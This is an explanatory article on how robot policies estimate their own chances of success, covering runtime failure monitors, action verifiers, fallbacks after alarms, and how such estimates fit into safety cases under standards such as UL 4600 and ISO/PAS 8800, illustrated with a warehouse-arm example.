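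The tasks were short and simple, and the researchers warn that a forecast made at the start can go out of date during longer ones. University of Colorado Boulder's *Designing autonomous robots for use on Mars and closer to home* (2024) describes their later fieldwork, in which a six-person crew at a simulated Mars base in Utah used a robot that assessed its chances of success before each task. After some early technical problems, the robot completed every site survey the crew requested. This shows that the system can work outside a laboratory, but not that its forecasts improved the crew's decisions.

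Showing people a percentage instead of a verbal grade may not be enough either. When participants in Sheidlower and colleagues' online study reported the highest confidence that a robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged about 76%. Participants saw few nearly perfect robots, but a manager with similar instincts would still send the warehouse arm far too often. Displaying the 97.1% threshold beside each estimate would make the two easier to compare.

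## Watching the run once it has started

A forecast made at the start can go out of date within seconds. Suppose the manager sends the warehouse arm for a bin in bright light, where it succeeds 98.1% of the time. If the bin is slipping in the gripper ten seconds later, that figure is no longer a sensible estimate for this run. A runtime monitor is a program that watches the run and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. It can use evidence that was unavailable at the start, such as the weight of a closed bin once the arm lifts it, a missed grasp or a movement towards the wrong shelf.

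The alarm helps only if it comes while the robot can still do something safe. If the arm is going to drop the bin at 25 seconds, an alarm at 18 seconds gives it 7 seconds to put the bin down. Published catch rates usually count any alarm before the end of a failed run, even one that comes after the drop.

The values from the previous section show how much timing matters. A safe success was worth 1, a bin moved by a person was worth 0.4 and a failure was worth −20. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly stops 5% of successes, and a person moves the bin whenever a stop is mistaken or comes in time to prevent a failure. The table gives the average value per bin.

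| Light | Arm without a monitor | Monitor, all alarms in time | Monitor, half the failure alarms too late | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Dim | −3.7 | 0.38 | −1.7 | 0.40 |

The monitor is worth having in bright light, even if half its alarms on failing runs come too late. In dim light, the arm would still do slightly worse than a person if every one of those alarms came in time.

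### Inconsistent plans and unfamiliar images

Many policies plan a series of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again from a new image. If a policy plans 16 actions and carries out 8, the last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. Sentinel, a monitor from 2024, compares these overlapping actions, and a large disagreement suggests that the policy is behaving erratically. But a policy can also fail while behaving consistently, for example by holding still. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) therefore pairs this check with a vision-language model that judges whether the task is progressing. Neither part needs recorded failures.

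FAIL-Detect (2025) also learns only from successful runs. It models how the policy internally represents images during those runs, and its score rises when a new image has an unlikely representation. A high score doesn't always mean the run will fail, because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar image.

FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, is designed to avoid such false alarms by requiring two warning signs at once. The first is a series of unfamiliar observations. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers, and a second network is trained on successful runs to reproduce those lists. The second network's error is higher on observations unlike those it was trained on, so FIPER uses that error to measure unfamiliarity.

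The second sign is uncertainty about what to do. FIPER samples many plans from the policy for the same observation and calculates their entropy, which is higher when the plans are spread over more options. Variance would be misleading because it can be high even when the policy has only two clear options. Suppose the arm can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and we divide the sideways positions into ten bins. If half the plans fall in the leftmost bin and half in the rightmost, the variance is high but the entropy is only ln 2, or 0.69. If the plans are spread evenly over all ten bins, the variance is lower but the entropy rises to ln 10, or 2.30.

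FIPER adds up each score over a short recent window. Sentinel's consistency score accumulates from the start of the run, so it detects failures late. It also detects them mostly because failed runs are longer. FAIL-Detect uses only the current moment, so one odd image can set off an alarm.

On five tasks, two of them with real robots, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 69% for FAIL-Detect's score and 68% for Sentinel's consistency check without the vision-language model. FIPER's accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. In the failures each method caught, the alarm came on average after 30% of the time limit for FIPER, 35% for FAIL-Detect and 42% for Sentinel. For the warehouse arm, with its 60-second limit, 30% would be 18 seconds.

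The averages also depend heavily on the alarm rule.

| FIPER's alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Changes during the run | 91% | 35% | 30% of the limit |
| Both signs | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% of the limit |
| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% of the limit |

Even with both signs and the constant threshold, which the conformal guarantee covers, 13% of successful runs were flagged, more than twice the average target of 5.5%. The researchers had deliberately changed some of the scenes, and the guarantee doesn't cover successes in those.

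### Detectors trained on the policy's internal activity

If engineers have recorded failures, they can train a detector to recognise them. SAFE (2025) learns to predict a run's outcome from a VLA's internal activity at each moment. The training data contain only one label per run, so SAFE applies that label to every moment of the run. If the warehouse arm drops a bin at 40 seconds, SAFE learns to treat the 40 seconds of correct movement before the drop as a sign of failure.

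Park and colleagues designed their detector, Hide-and-Seek, to find the moments when a run goes wrong without labels beyond each run's outcome. In training, the highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful one by a set margin. The detector also finds the sharpest rise in score within each failed run and learns to give higher scores after it than before. On OpenVLA, this raised balanced accuracy by 19.4 percentage points over a similar detector trained with every moment given its run's label. The alarms came close to the moment that GPT-5.2 marked in the videos as the start of the failure. An alarm at that point leaves time to react to a poor grasp but not to a fall.

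The table shows balanced accuracy on tasks in the detector's training data and on held-out tasks. The SAFE column is for the simpler of its two versions, which usually did better. Park and colleagues also supplied failure examples to FAIL-Detect's score to make the comparison fairer.

| Test | Hide-and-Seek: familiar / new tasks | SAFE: familiar / new tasks | FAIL-Detect's score: familiar / new tasks |
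|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, long simulated tasks | 85% / 83% | 82% / 78% | 66% / 55% |
| π0.5, VLABench simulation | 86% / 71% | 79% / 64% | 62% / 67% |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 97% / 91% | 99% / 80% | 70% / 66% |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen | 97% / 97% | 78% / 88% | 90% / 84% |

Accuracy usually fell on new tasks, but SAFE did 10 points better on the new kitchen tasks than on the familiar ones, so accuracy depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. A warehouse that adds a new type of bin should measure the monitor's accuracy on that bin instead of assuming a typical drop.

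These scores are averages over thresholds that target false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs. Without a monitor, the warehouse arm would complete 940 of every 1,000 runs. At a 20% false alarm rate, the monitor would stop 188 of those 940. The detectors also need examples of failure for training, and the arm has only 12.

A vision-language model that watches the camera images needs no such training. In Park and colleagues' test, an 8-billion-parameter model had a balanced accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 84.3% for Hide-and-Seek. It took 2.3 seconds per judgement, while Hide-and-Seek took a thousandth of a second. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels more than a metre in that time. A model this slow could detect that a robot has stalled, but it would probably react too late to prevent a collision.

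### Attention to the right object

Attention weights inside a VLA determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next action. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, October 2026) uses them to check whether a policy is attending to the objects named in its instruction. Its monitor adds up the attention on each object and reduces the result to four numbers: the attention on the named objects, on the strongest competitor, on everything else and on the gripper. For "put the bowl on the plate", the bowl and plate are the named objects, and a stove might be the competitor.

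The monitor compares how these numbers change during the run with how they changed during one successful run of the same task. Two good runs can go through the same phases at different speeds, so the monitor uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to find the best match without changing the order of events. One score measures how much the run so far differs from the beginning of the successful run. It rises if the policy's attention shifts to the stove. The other measures whether the whole sequence has appeared, which catches a policy that starts correctly and then stalls. The monitor ignores the first 2 seconds and stops the robot if either score stays too high for 3 seconds, so it can't stop a run before 5 seconds.

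Darwish and colleagues tested it on ten simulated tasks with 130 reworded instructions and a limit of 20 seconds.

| Policy | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Median time of stop in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

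These figures are much better than FIPER's, but the test was narrower. Every object started in the same place in every run, and only the wording of the instruction changed, so many failures probably involved going to the wrong object. When the monitor missed a failure, the policy had usually attended to the right object and then physically missed it. The warehouse arm gets much the same instruction each time, so I expect missed grasps and slips to cause most of its failures, and this monitor to catch a smaller share of them than it did in the test.

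The false-stop rates are low partly because the researchers set the threshold from the same successful runs used to measure them, leaving out one at a time. When they used separate runs for the two parts of the calibration, which gives a proper conformal guarantee, the monitor stopped 76% to 100% of failures, depending on the policy. They computed all the stops from recorded simulations and have not tried the monitor on a real robot.

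With the same stopping rule, a detector trained on internal activity, similar to SAFE, caught 73% to 100% of failures. The policy's uncertainty about its actions, measured as in FIPER, caught 15% to 91% on the three policies where it could be calculated. A warehouse can't assume that a signal that works for one policy will work for another.

### Updating the forecast during the run

A manager weighing costs would prefer an updated probability to an alarm, which only signals that failure looks likely. Huang and colleagues' VLAConf, which is based on a policy's familiarity with successful demonstrations, can produce such a probability at any moment. On OpenVLA-OFT, its Brier score improved from 0.161 before the run to 0.107 halfway through. On π0.5, its AUROC for detecting failures during the run was 0.876, compared with 0.731 for a simple predictor trained on the same internal features.

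Almost all of the improvement on OpenVLA-OFT depended on giving the network the number of steps elapsed. Without it, the score went only from 0.169 to 0.166. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the same scene meaning different things at different times. For example, an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after one. However, if "halfway" means half of each run's eventual length, a failed run's halfway point comes later than a successful run's, so the step number would partly reveal whether the run failed.

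The results on a real arm are less encouraging. Over 151 runs of three tasks, VLAConf's Brier scores were 0.053 for putting a cup on a table, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always forecasting each task's success rate would have scored slightly better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250.

A world model could also update the forecast by simulating the rest of the run, but doing this after every image would take a lot of computing. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* uses event-triggered re-assessment, which repeats the full forecast only when something unexpected happens. Suppose that the warehouse arm always gripped the bin within 14 seconds in 100 simulated runs, but in the real run it is still reaching at 20 seconds. The program therefore simulates 100 new runs from the arm's present position with 40 seconds left, and 55 of them succeed.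 With a 55% chance of success, continuing is worth 21 × 0.55 − 20, or about −8.5, so the arm should stop.

The program needs a rule for what counts as surprising. If it checked once a second for 60 seconds and repeated the forecast whenever an observation fell in the least likely 5% of its predictions, it would do so at least once in about 95% of ordinary runs, assuming independent checks. A needless forecast is less serious than a false stop because it uses only computing time. A bigger problem is that the new forecast comes from the same model that was just wrong. If a worn motor slows the arm and the model doesn't represent the wear, the new simulations will start from the right position but still move too fast. Repeated surprises are therefore a reason to stop the run, even if each new forecast predicts success.

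### Checking a block of actions before it runs

A verifier scores a short block of planned actions before the robot carries them out, so it can reject a bad movement in advance. The block covers only the next second or so.

In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have the policy propose two plans for each image. For each plan, a small network estimates the chance that the task will eventually succeed if the robot carries out the first eight actions. The robot then carries out the eight actions with the higher estimate. The network learns from earlier runs of the same policy, using only their final outcomes. Its input includes a summary of up to three previous blocks of actions.

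On a real arm, using a small verifier network to choose between plans raised the success rate from 67 of 150 runs (44.7%) to 101 of 150 (67.3%). The largest gain, from 64% to 94%, came in placing a soft toy on a plate, where the policy alone sometimes closed the gripper before reaching the toy. In simulation, the success rate rose only from 78.8% to 82.3%. With 600 runs in each condition, that difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so chance could explain it. Each decision took about 0.72 seconds, 5% longer than without the verifier. When GPT-6 Astra chose between the plans instead, a decision took 7.4 seconds, and with GPT-5 it took 28. Neither had a higher success rate than the verifier.

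Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) address a different choice in *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution*, namely how much of a plan to carry out before looking again. Their verifier predicts how the policy would internally represent the scene after each further group of actions, and estimates the probability q that success is still possible at that point, given that it was possible before. The score for the first h groups is the product

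S(h) = q(1) × q(2) × … × q(h).

Suppose a plan contains groups of five actions, and the first four have q values of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.80. The products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.75. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot carries out the first 15 actions and then takes a new image. (The real method also adjusts the score for the plan's length.)

The method succeeded in 74.4% of 90 runs on a real arm, compared with 41.1% for the best single fixed block length, ten actions. Different tasks suit different lengths, which explains part of the gap. Choosing the best fixed length for each of the three tasks would have given an average of 54.4%. In one simulated test, the method succeeded in 94.65% of runs and an earlier adaptive method, AutoHorizon, in 94.45%. The researchers didn't test AutoHorizon on the real arm.

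Neither verifier can keep the robot from moving. Hsieh and colleagues' robot carries out the better of two plans even if both are bad, and Kim and colleagues' robot always carries out at least the shortest block. Both verifiers also change what the robot does, so adding one creates a new policy. If the warehouse added either verifier, its 200 test runs would no longer measure the arm's success rate, and it would have to test the arm again with the verifier.

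The verifier in *HELM* rejects an action if it estimates more than a 65% chance of failure within five steps, and the robot starts a recovery instead. Its AUROC was 0.847 with a stored image from earlier in the run and 0.791 without one. Memory helps because an action can look fine in the current image and still be wrong. For example, the robot may try to put away a mug that it has already put away.

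### Monitors that keep learning

A monitor trained before deployment can become outdated when the policy or the task changes. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, published in November 2026, Jadhav and colleagues update theirs after every run, using only whether the run succeeded. They keep most of the monitor's network fixed and recalculate its last layer, whose weights θ turn the network's summary z of each moment into a risk score. The new weights minimise

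Σ ρ^age × (y − θ · z)² + a × ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here y is 1 for a moment from a failed run and 0 otherwise. Every run gets the same total weight before the discount ρ^age reduces the influence of older runs. The second term keeps θ close to its original values θ₀, so a few unusual runs can't change the monitor much. The full formula also has a small term for stability. Updating the monitor doesn't require storing past runs.

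The researchers replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real robot arms, switching without warning to a new task or a new version of the policy. After the switch, the updated monitor had an average AUROC of 0.656 within tasks, compared with 0.536 for the frozen one. In the first ten runs after a switch, both monitors scored 0.53, but in runs 21 to 30 the updated one scored 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. A warehouse that installed a new policy would therefore have little protection during the first runs, when it probably needs it most.

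The updated monitor also did worse than the frozen one when nothing had changed, averaging 0.56 on the first task, before any switch, against 0.62. Companies usually know when they have changed a robot's task, so they could retrain the monitor then. The updated monitor was only 0.044 better than one that the researchers retrained from scratch at the exact moment of the switch.

Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet run the monitor live on a robot, that their simulated tests used one family of policies, and that their real recordings were too few to measure false alarms at a useful threshold. In simulation, the updated monitor raised an alarm in 48% of failing runs before the time of the task's fastest success, compared with 39% for the frozen one. But they point out that an alarm that early doesn't mean the robot could still have recovered.

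They also note that stopping a run hides its outcome. Suppose a monitor stops 90% of the warehouse arm's failures and 10% of its successes. Out of 1,000 runs, the warehouse would observe 846 successes but only 6 of the 60 failures. The monitor would lose most of the evidence it needs to keep learning, and nobody would know which alarms had been right. As with an outdated predictor, the warehouse could let a small random share of the flagged runs continue, but under supervision.

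### What to do after an alarm

A fallback is the action a robot takes after an alarm. The obvious one is to stop and call a person, but stopping isn't always safe. A drone can't safely switch off its motors in the air, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. Even for the warehouse arm, the right fallback depends on what it is doing.

| When the alarm sounds | If the arm freezes | Safer fallback |
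|---|---|---|
| It is reaching for the bin | The bin stays on the shelf | Freeze |
| It is pressing too hard on the shelf | It may keep pressing | Back away |
| It is carrying a slipping bin | The bin may still fall | Lower the bin to the nearest surface |
| The bin is half on the cart | The bin may tip if the gripper opens | Hold the bin until a person comes |

The danger can also come from something the robot has already done. When Darwish and colleagues told OpenVLA to "put the rack in the stove", it turned the stove on and left it unattended. Stopping the arm then would leave the stove on, so a safe fallback would also have to turn it off.

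Some fallbacks try to rescue the task. The robot in *HELM* stores images at regular points in the run, and after an alarm it tries to return to the last good point and start again from there. This and the system's other additions raised OpenVLA's success rate on long simulated tasks from 58.4% to 81.5%. A version that continues from the current position instead of going back reached 76.3%. When the researchers moved an object or changed the gripper's state partway through, the robot recovered in 54.2% of runs with the version that goes back, 38.7% with the one that continues and 12.3% with OpenVLA alone. Going back works only if the robot can undo what it has done, which it can't if it has broken a bottle, for example. For real robots, *HELM* recommends the version that doesn't go back, though all its tests were in simulation.

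The robot can also briefly hand over control to a more capable policy. Huang and colleagues allowed this once per run, for up to four blocks of actions, when VLAConf's confidence was low. Help in 10% of 300 simulated runs raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%. Help given at random in 9% of runs raised it only to 89.7%, so the timing and choice of runs seem to matter. With help in 30% of runs, the success rate was 92.0%, lower than with help in 10%. The researchers chose which runs to help by looking at complete recordings, which a robot can't do during a run, so a live system might do worse.

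False alarms matter more when the fallback has risks of its own. With the monitor from the start of this section, the warehouse arm would stop in about 101 of 1,000 runs, 54 that were going to fail and 47 that were going to succeed. If lowering the bin damaged it 2% of the time, these stops would damage about two bins, one of them in a run that would have succeeded.

The warehouse can measure this risk by setting off the alarm at random moments in test runs and recording whether each stop is safe. If 59 such stops in a row are safe, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of stops at random moments are unsafe. The warehouse should also test stops during slips and bad grasps, because real alarms will mostly come when something is already going wrong.

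## Using the estimate in a safety case

The warehouse now has a measured success rate, a predictor, a monitor and a fallback. It still has to show that together they make the arm safe enough to use, and a high success rate isn't enough to show that. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended in 99% of them makes 100 mistakes a day. Whether 100 mistakes are acceptable depends on how bad they are and on what prevents them from doing harm.

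*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the arm succeeds safely in at least 90% of runs". Evidence, such as a test record, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

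Suppose the warehouse's main claim is that version 3 of the policy is acceptably safe for moving bins to the cart. The argument is that a run can do harm only if the predictor lets it start, the policy fails, and the monitor or the fallback then fails. Suppose also that the predictor and the monitor both use the arm's camera, and that the developers tested them on 100 staged failures, for example by wedging bins so that the arm couldn't grip them properly.

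| Part | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | At least 90.5% of runs succeed safely | 188 successes in 200 test runs | Real runs have the same mix of conditions as the tests |
| Per-run check | The predictor catches 90% of failures before the start | 90 of 100 staged failures | Real failures resemble staged ones |
| Monitor | The monitor catches 90% of failures in time | 90 of 100 staged failures | It works equally well on failures the predictor missed |
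| Fallback | Fewer than 5% of stops are unsafe | 59 safe stops in a row | Real alarms come at moments like those in the tests |

### When one cause defeats several safeguards

Multiplying the failure rates in this table is correct only if the three failures are independent. The policy fails in 6% of runs, the predictor misses 10% of failures and the monitor misses 10%. If the three are independent, the predictor and the monitor would both miss a failure in 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.06% of runs, or 6 in 10,000.

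The arm's failures, the predictor's misses and the monitor's misses probably aren't independent, because dim light affects all three. The arm fails more often in dim light, and the predictor and the monitor have to work from the same dark images. Suppose the developers staged 80 of their failures in bright light and 20 in dim light, to match the usual mix, and the predictor and the monitor each missed 2 of the 80 bright-light failures (2.5%) and 8 of the 20 dim-light failures (40%). The table shows what would happen in 10,000 runs if the two missed failures independently within each light level.

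| Light | Runs | Policy failures | Missed by the predictor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 8,000 | 150 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Dim | 2,000 | 450 | 180 | 72 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 184 | 72 |

The true figure is 72, so multiplying the averages understated it by a factor of 12. Most of the error arises because only a fifth of the staged failures were in dim light, compared with three quarters of the arm's real failures. The predictor would therefore catch 69% of real failures, not 90%. If the monitor missed exactly the same failures as the predictor, 184 would get past both, about 31 times the original estimate.

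Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make robots safe to deploy, warns against pooling evidence without considering such failures. It notes that backup components may share software, communications, calibration or power. For example, if the warehouse's monitor and fallback both run on the arm's main computer, a crash disables both, but a force limit built into the motor controller would still work.

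A light meter would remove much of this problem because it doesn't use the camera. If the arm ran only when the meter showed bright light, between 0.1 and 4 failures per 10,000 jobs would get past both the predictor and the monitor. If the meter wrongly showed bright light in 1% of dim runs, that would add 0.7 to 1.8 failures per 10,000 jobs. A meter on the ceiling can't detect a dirty lens, which darkens the image in a well-lit aisle, but a simple check on the image's brightness could.

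### What the standards require

UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, is built around the safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the edition that added trucks. The standard requires vehicle developers to consider a long list of hazards and argue that the risk is acceptable despite them, but it doesn't prescribe a technology.

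Developers can exclude a condition from a vehicle's operating conditions, but then they have to argue that the exclusion is itself safe. In an example from UL (2023), a vehicle isn't meant to drive in snow, but its safety case still has to cover snow that nobody forecast. The case includes an argument that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and evidence that snow is rare enough in the area for the risk from occasional stops to be acceptable. By the same reasoning, if the warehouse excluded dim light, its safety case would have to cover what happens when a lamp fails while the arm is holding a bin.

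The standard also covers biased test data and inaccurate simulators, but not the effectiveness of human supervisors. A company that relies on a supervisor to catch nine failures in ten would need other evidence that the supervisor can do so.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in ordinary road vehicles. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead gives principles for writing an assurance argument specific to each project. ISO already lists it as due for revision.

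*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example in which a car has to recognise stop signs. One requirement is to detect a sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it. People who had no part in developing the detector create the data for its final tests. The developers have to report any part of the input range where the detector doesn't meet its requirements, so that the rest of the vehicle can compensate. For the warehouse arm, that would mean reporting the 77.5% success rate in dim light separately instead of including it only in the 94% average. In Hawkins's design, a step before the detector can reject images that are too dark and put the vehicle into a safe state.

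For the stop-sign requirement, multiplying per-frame miss rates can understate the risk, because fog that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next two as well. If the detector misses 5% of frames, multiplying gives about a 1 in 8,000 chance of missing three in a row, but this assumes the misses are independent.

*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, is guidance rather than a standard. It describes a six-stage process with reusable patterns for safety arguments, and was designed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to policies that learn from rewards. It sets requirements for whole runs because it is hard to say whether a single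 action by such a policy is safe.

In the paper's example, a simulated delivery vehicle must have at least a 60% probability of reaching its goal before its energy runs out. It must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. A third requirement gives a collision probability of 0.1, presumably as a maximum, though the wording is unclear. An independent team plans the final tests. If the developers trained the policy in a simulator, they also have to show that the simulator reproduces real motion and covers the conditions of use.

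The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning follows a similar approach. Applicants define the conditions in which a system will operate and show how they trained and tested it for those conditions.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and declare measures of accuracy. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

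### Whether a system's own estimate counts as evidence

UL 4600's scope statement doesn't mention a system's estimate of its own success, but the standard's test for a valid argument suggests how to treat one. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), that test requires evidence to support every claim, and factual, objective data to support the evidence. A policy's output of "95% confident" doesn't meet the test, but a record showing that about 95% of runs succeeded when the policy gave that output could.

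A tested estimate could therefore support the claim that the warehouse sends the arm only on suitable runs, or that the arm stops when it should. It can't replace test runs as evidence that the average success rate is high enough. For example, testers need to verify Imrie and colleagues' 60% requirement regardless of the policy's own confidence.

ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to AI that serves as a safety mechanism. In a car, a learned predictor that blocked risky runs would need an assurance argument, just as the policy does. ISO's August 2024 draft lists confidence calibration among the measures developers can take during training, but in an informative annex, which offers advice and sets no requirements.

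### Keeping the argument up to date

Traditional safety cases suit machines that stay the same after approval. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and can change without notice. Even a frozen policy can run in conditions its developers didn't test. In continuous assurance, engineers keep collecting data after deployment and use them to strengthen, weaken or withdraw the claims in the safety case.

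*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking monitors directly to claims. An assumption monitor checks something the argument depends on, such as the quality of sensor data. A confidence monitor tracks a score for the claim itself. If an assumption fails or the score drops below a set level, such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim for review. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and collect new evidence only where they need it.

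If the warehouse replaced the arm's camera, for example, it would have to re-examine the claims about the success rate, the predictor and the monitor. The evidence for the fallback might still be valid if the fallback doesn't use the camera. Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate their framework with a robot that inspects a nuclear store, but so far they have built only the part used before deployment.

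*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a lack of recorded harm in field data may reflect light use, cautious operators, poor reporting or luck rather than safety. It recommends recording near misses, unsafe successes and human corrections as well as accidents.

ISO/PAS 8800 includes regular re-evaluation of the assurance argument, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) finds that the specification doesn't fully deal with systems that learn or adapt while in use.

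### CUBICS: estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, offer a way to update a safety case from field data without hiding weak spots in an average. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as "rainy night", and keep a separate count of successes and failures for each. They express the counts in subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures,

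belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1, and uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. The estimated success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty, which equals the Bayesian posterior mean under a uniform prior.

Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS on a neural network that detects people in photographs taken from cars. A detected person counts as a success and a missed one as a failure. The last two rows of the table apply the same formulas to the warehouse arm.

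| Situation | Successes | Failures | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, all photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 34.7% | 0.01% | 65.3% |
| Detector, clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 35.0% | 0.05% | 65.0% |
| Detector, rainy night | 218 | 157 | 57.8% | 41.6% | 0.5% | 58.1% |
| Detector, fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 20.8% | 70.8% | 8.3% | 25.0% |
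| Arm, bright light | 157 | 3 | 96.9% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 97.5% |
| Arm, dim light | 31 | 9 | 73.8% | 21.4% | 4.8% | 76.2% |

An engineer who saw only the overall 65.3%, with almost no uncertainty, would not have known that the detector missed 17 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues suggest either not using the detector in such conditions or collecting more data first. They class its performance here as adequate but uncertain, which seems too generous. Even with only 22 cases, the 95% upper bound on the detection rate is 42%, far below the rate on a clear day. That bound assumes the cases are independent, but several of the 22 people may have been in the same photograph.

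CUBICS can also combine the situations into one overall estimate, weighted by how often each occurs. For the detector, this gives 65.3%, the same as pooling the counts, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, because it accounts for some situations having few data and for their frequencies being estimates.

In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 trials, but the current situation was always known. When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If there is an 80% chance that the light was bright, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for bright light and 0.2 to the count for dim light.

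This rule ignores the fact that a failure is itself evidence about the light. Suppose nobody had recorded the light during the warehouse arm's 200 runs, and the developers knew only that 80% of runs are in bright light. CUBICS would assign 9.6 of the 12 failures to bright light and 2.4 to dim light, which makes the failure rate 6% in both. In fact, 9 of the failures happened in dim light. Herd and colleagues saw a similar effect when they deliberately miscategorized clear-day results, which made the estimates for bad weather too high. It is therefore essential to know the situation, and a light meter would help with this too.

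CUBICS also gives old results the same weight as new ones. Suppose the arm has made 10,000 bright runs and succeeded in 98.1% of them when a worn motor cuts its success rate to 90%. The estimate would stay above 97.1%, the threshold for sending the arm, for about 1,400 more runs, and about 140 of those would fail. The warehouse could discount older runs or keep a separate count for the last few hundred. Herd and colleagues plan to add discounting.

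The number of situations is another difficulty. Six conditions with three levels each make 729 situations, so 200 test runs would leave most of them untested. The estimate for an untested situation is 50% with complete uncertainty. The method also can't account for a situation that nobody thought to include. Herd and colleagues tested it on a single detector, not on a policy that has to complete a whole task.

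### Earlier deployment, or one more part to assure

One view is that predicting individual runs lets a company deploy a policy sooner. The warehouse arm is worth using only in bright light, so the company can start with those runs instead of waiting for a policy that also works in dim light. Herd and colleagues likewise want engineers to use estimates for each situation to decide where a system may operate.

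*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes a form of self-assessment a condition for greater autonomy. The survey proposes six levels of trustworthiness, from T0 to T5. At T1, a robot does narrow, predefined work within physical limits while a person watches constantly. At T3, it handles a complete task in conditions that its developers have validated, such as picking and placing known types of object in a warehouse. A T3 robot has to detect when its assumptions no longer justify continuing, early enough to stop safely or ask for help.

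The opposing view is that an unproven predictor is one more part that can fail. It needs its own tests, with enough policy failures to measure how many it catches, and a new version of the policy can make those tests outdated. The same survey warns that monitors can fail because of gaps in coverage, outdated information, wrong thresholds or too many alarms. It also caps a robot's level at that of its least well-supported safety-critical part, so adding a poorly tested predictor wouldn't raise the level if the safety case depended on it.

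*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying more on parts that engineers can check formally. In this design, a learned controller operates the system, and a monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller when it detects danger. That makes the fallback easier to trust, but the monitor still has to detect the danger in time.

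I think the objection is right about learned predictors but weaker against simple ones. The warehouse can check a light meter in an afternoon with a lamp and a second meter, but testing a camera-based predictor properly might take about 1,000 runs because failures are rare.

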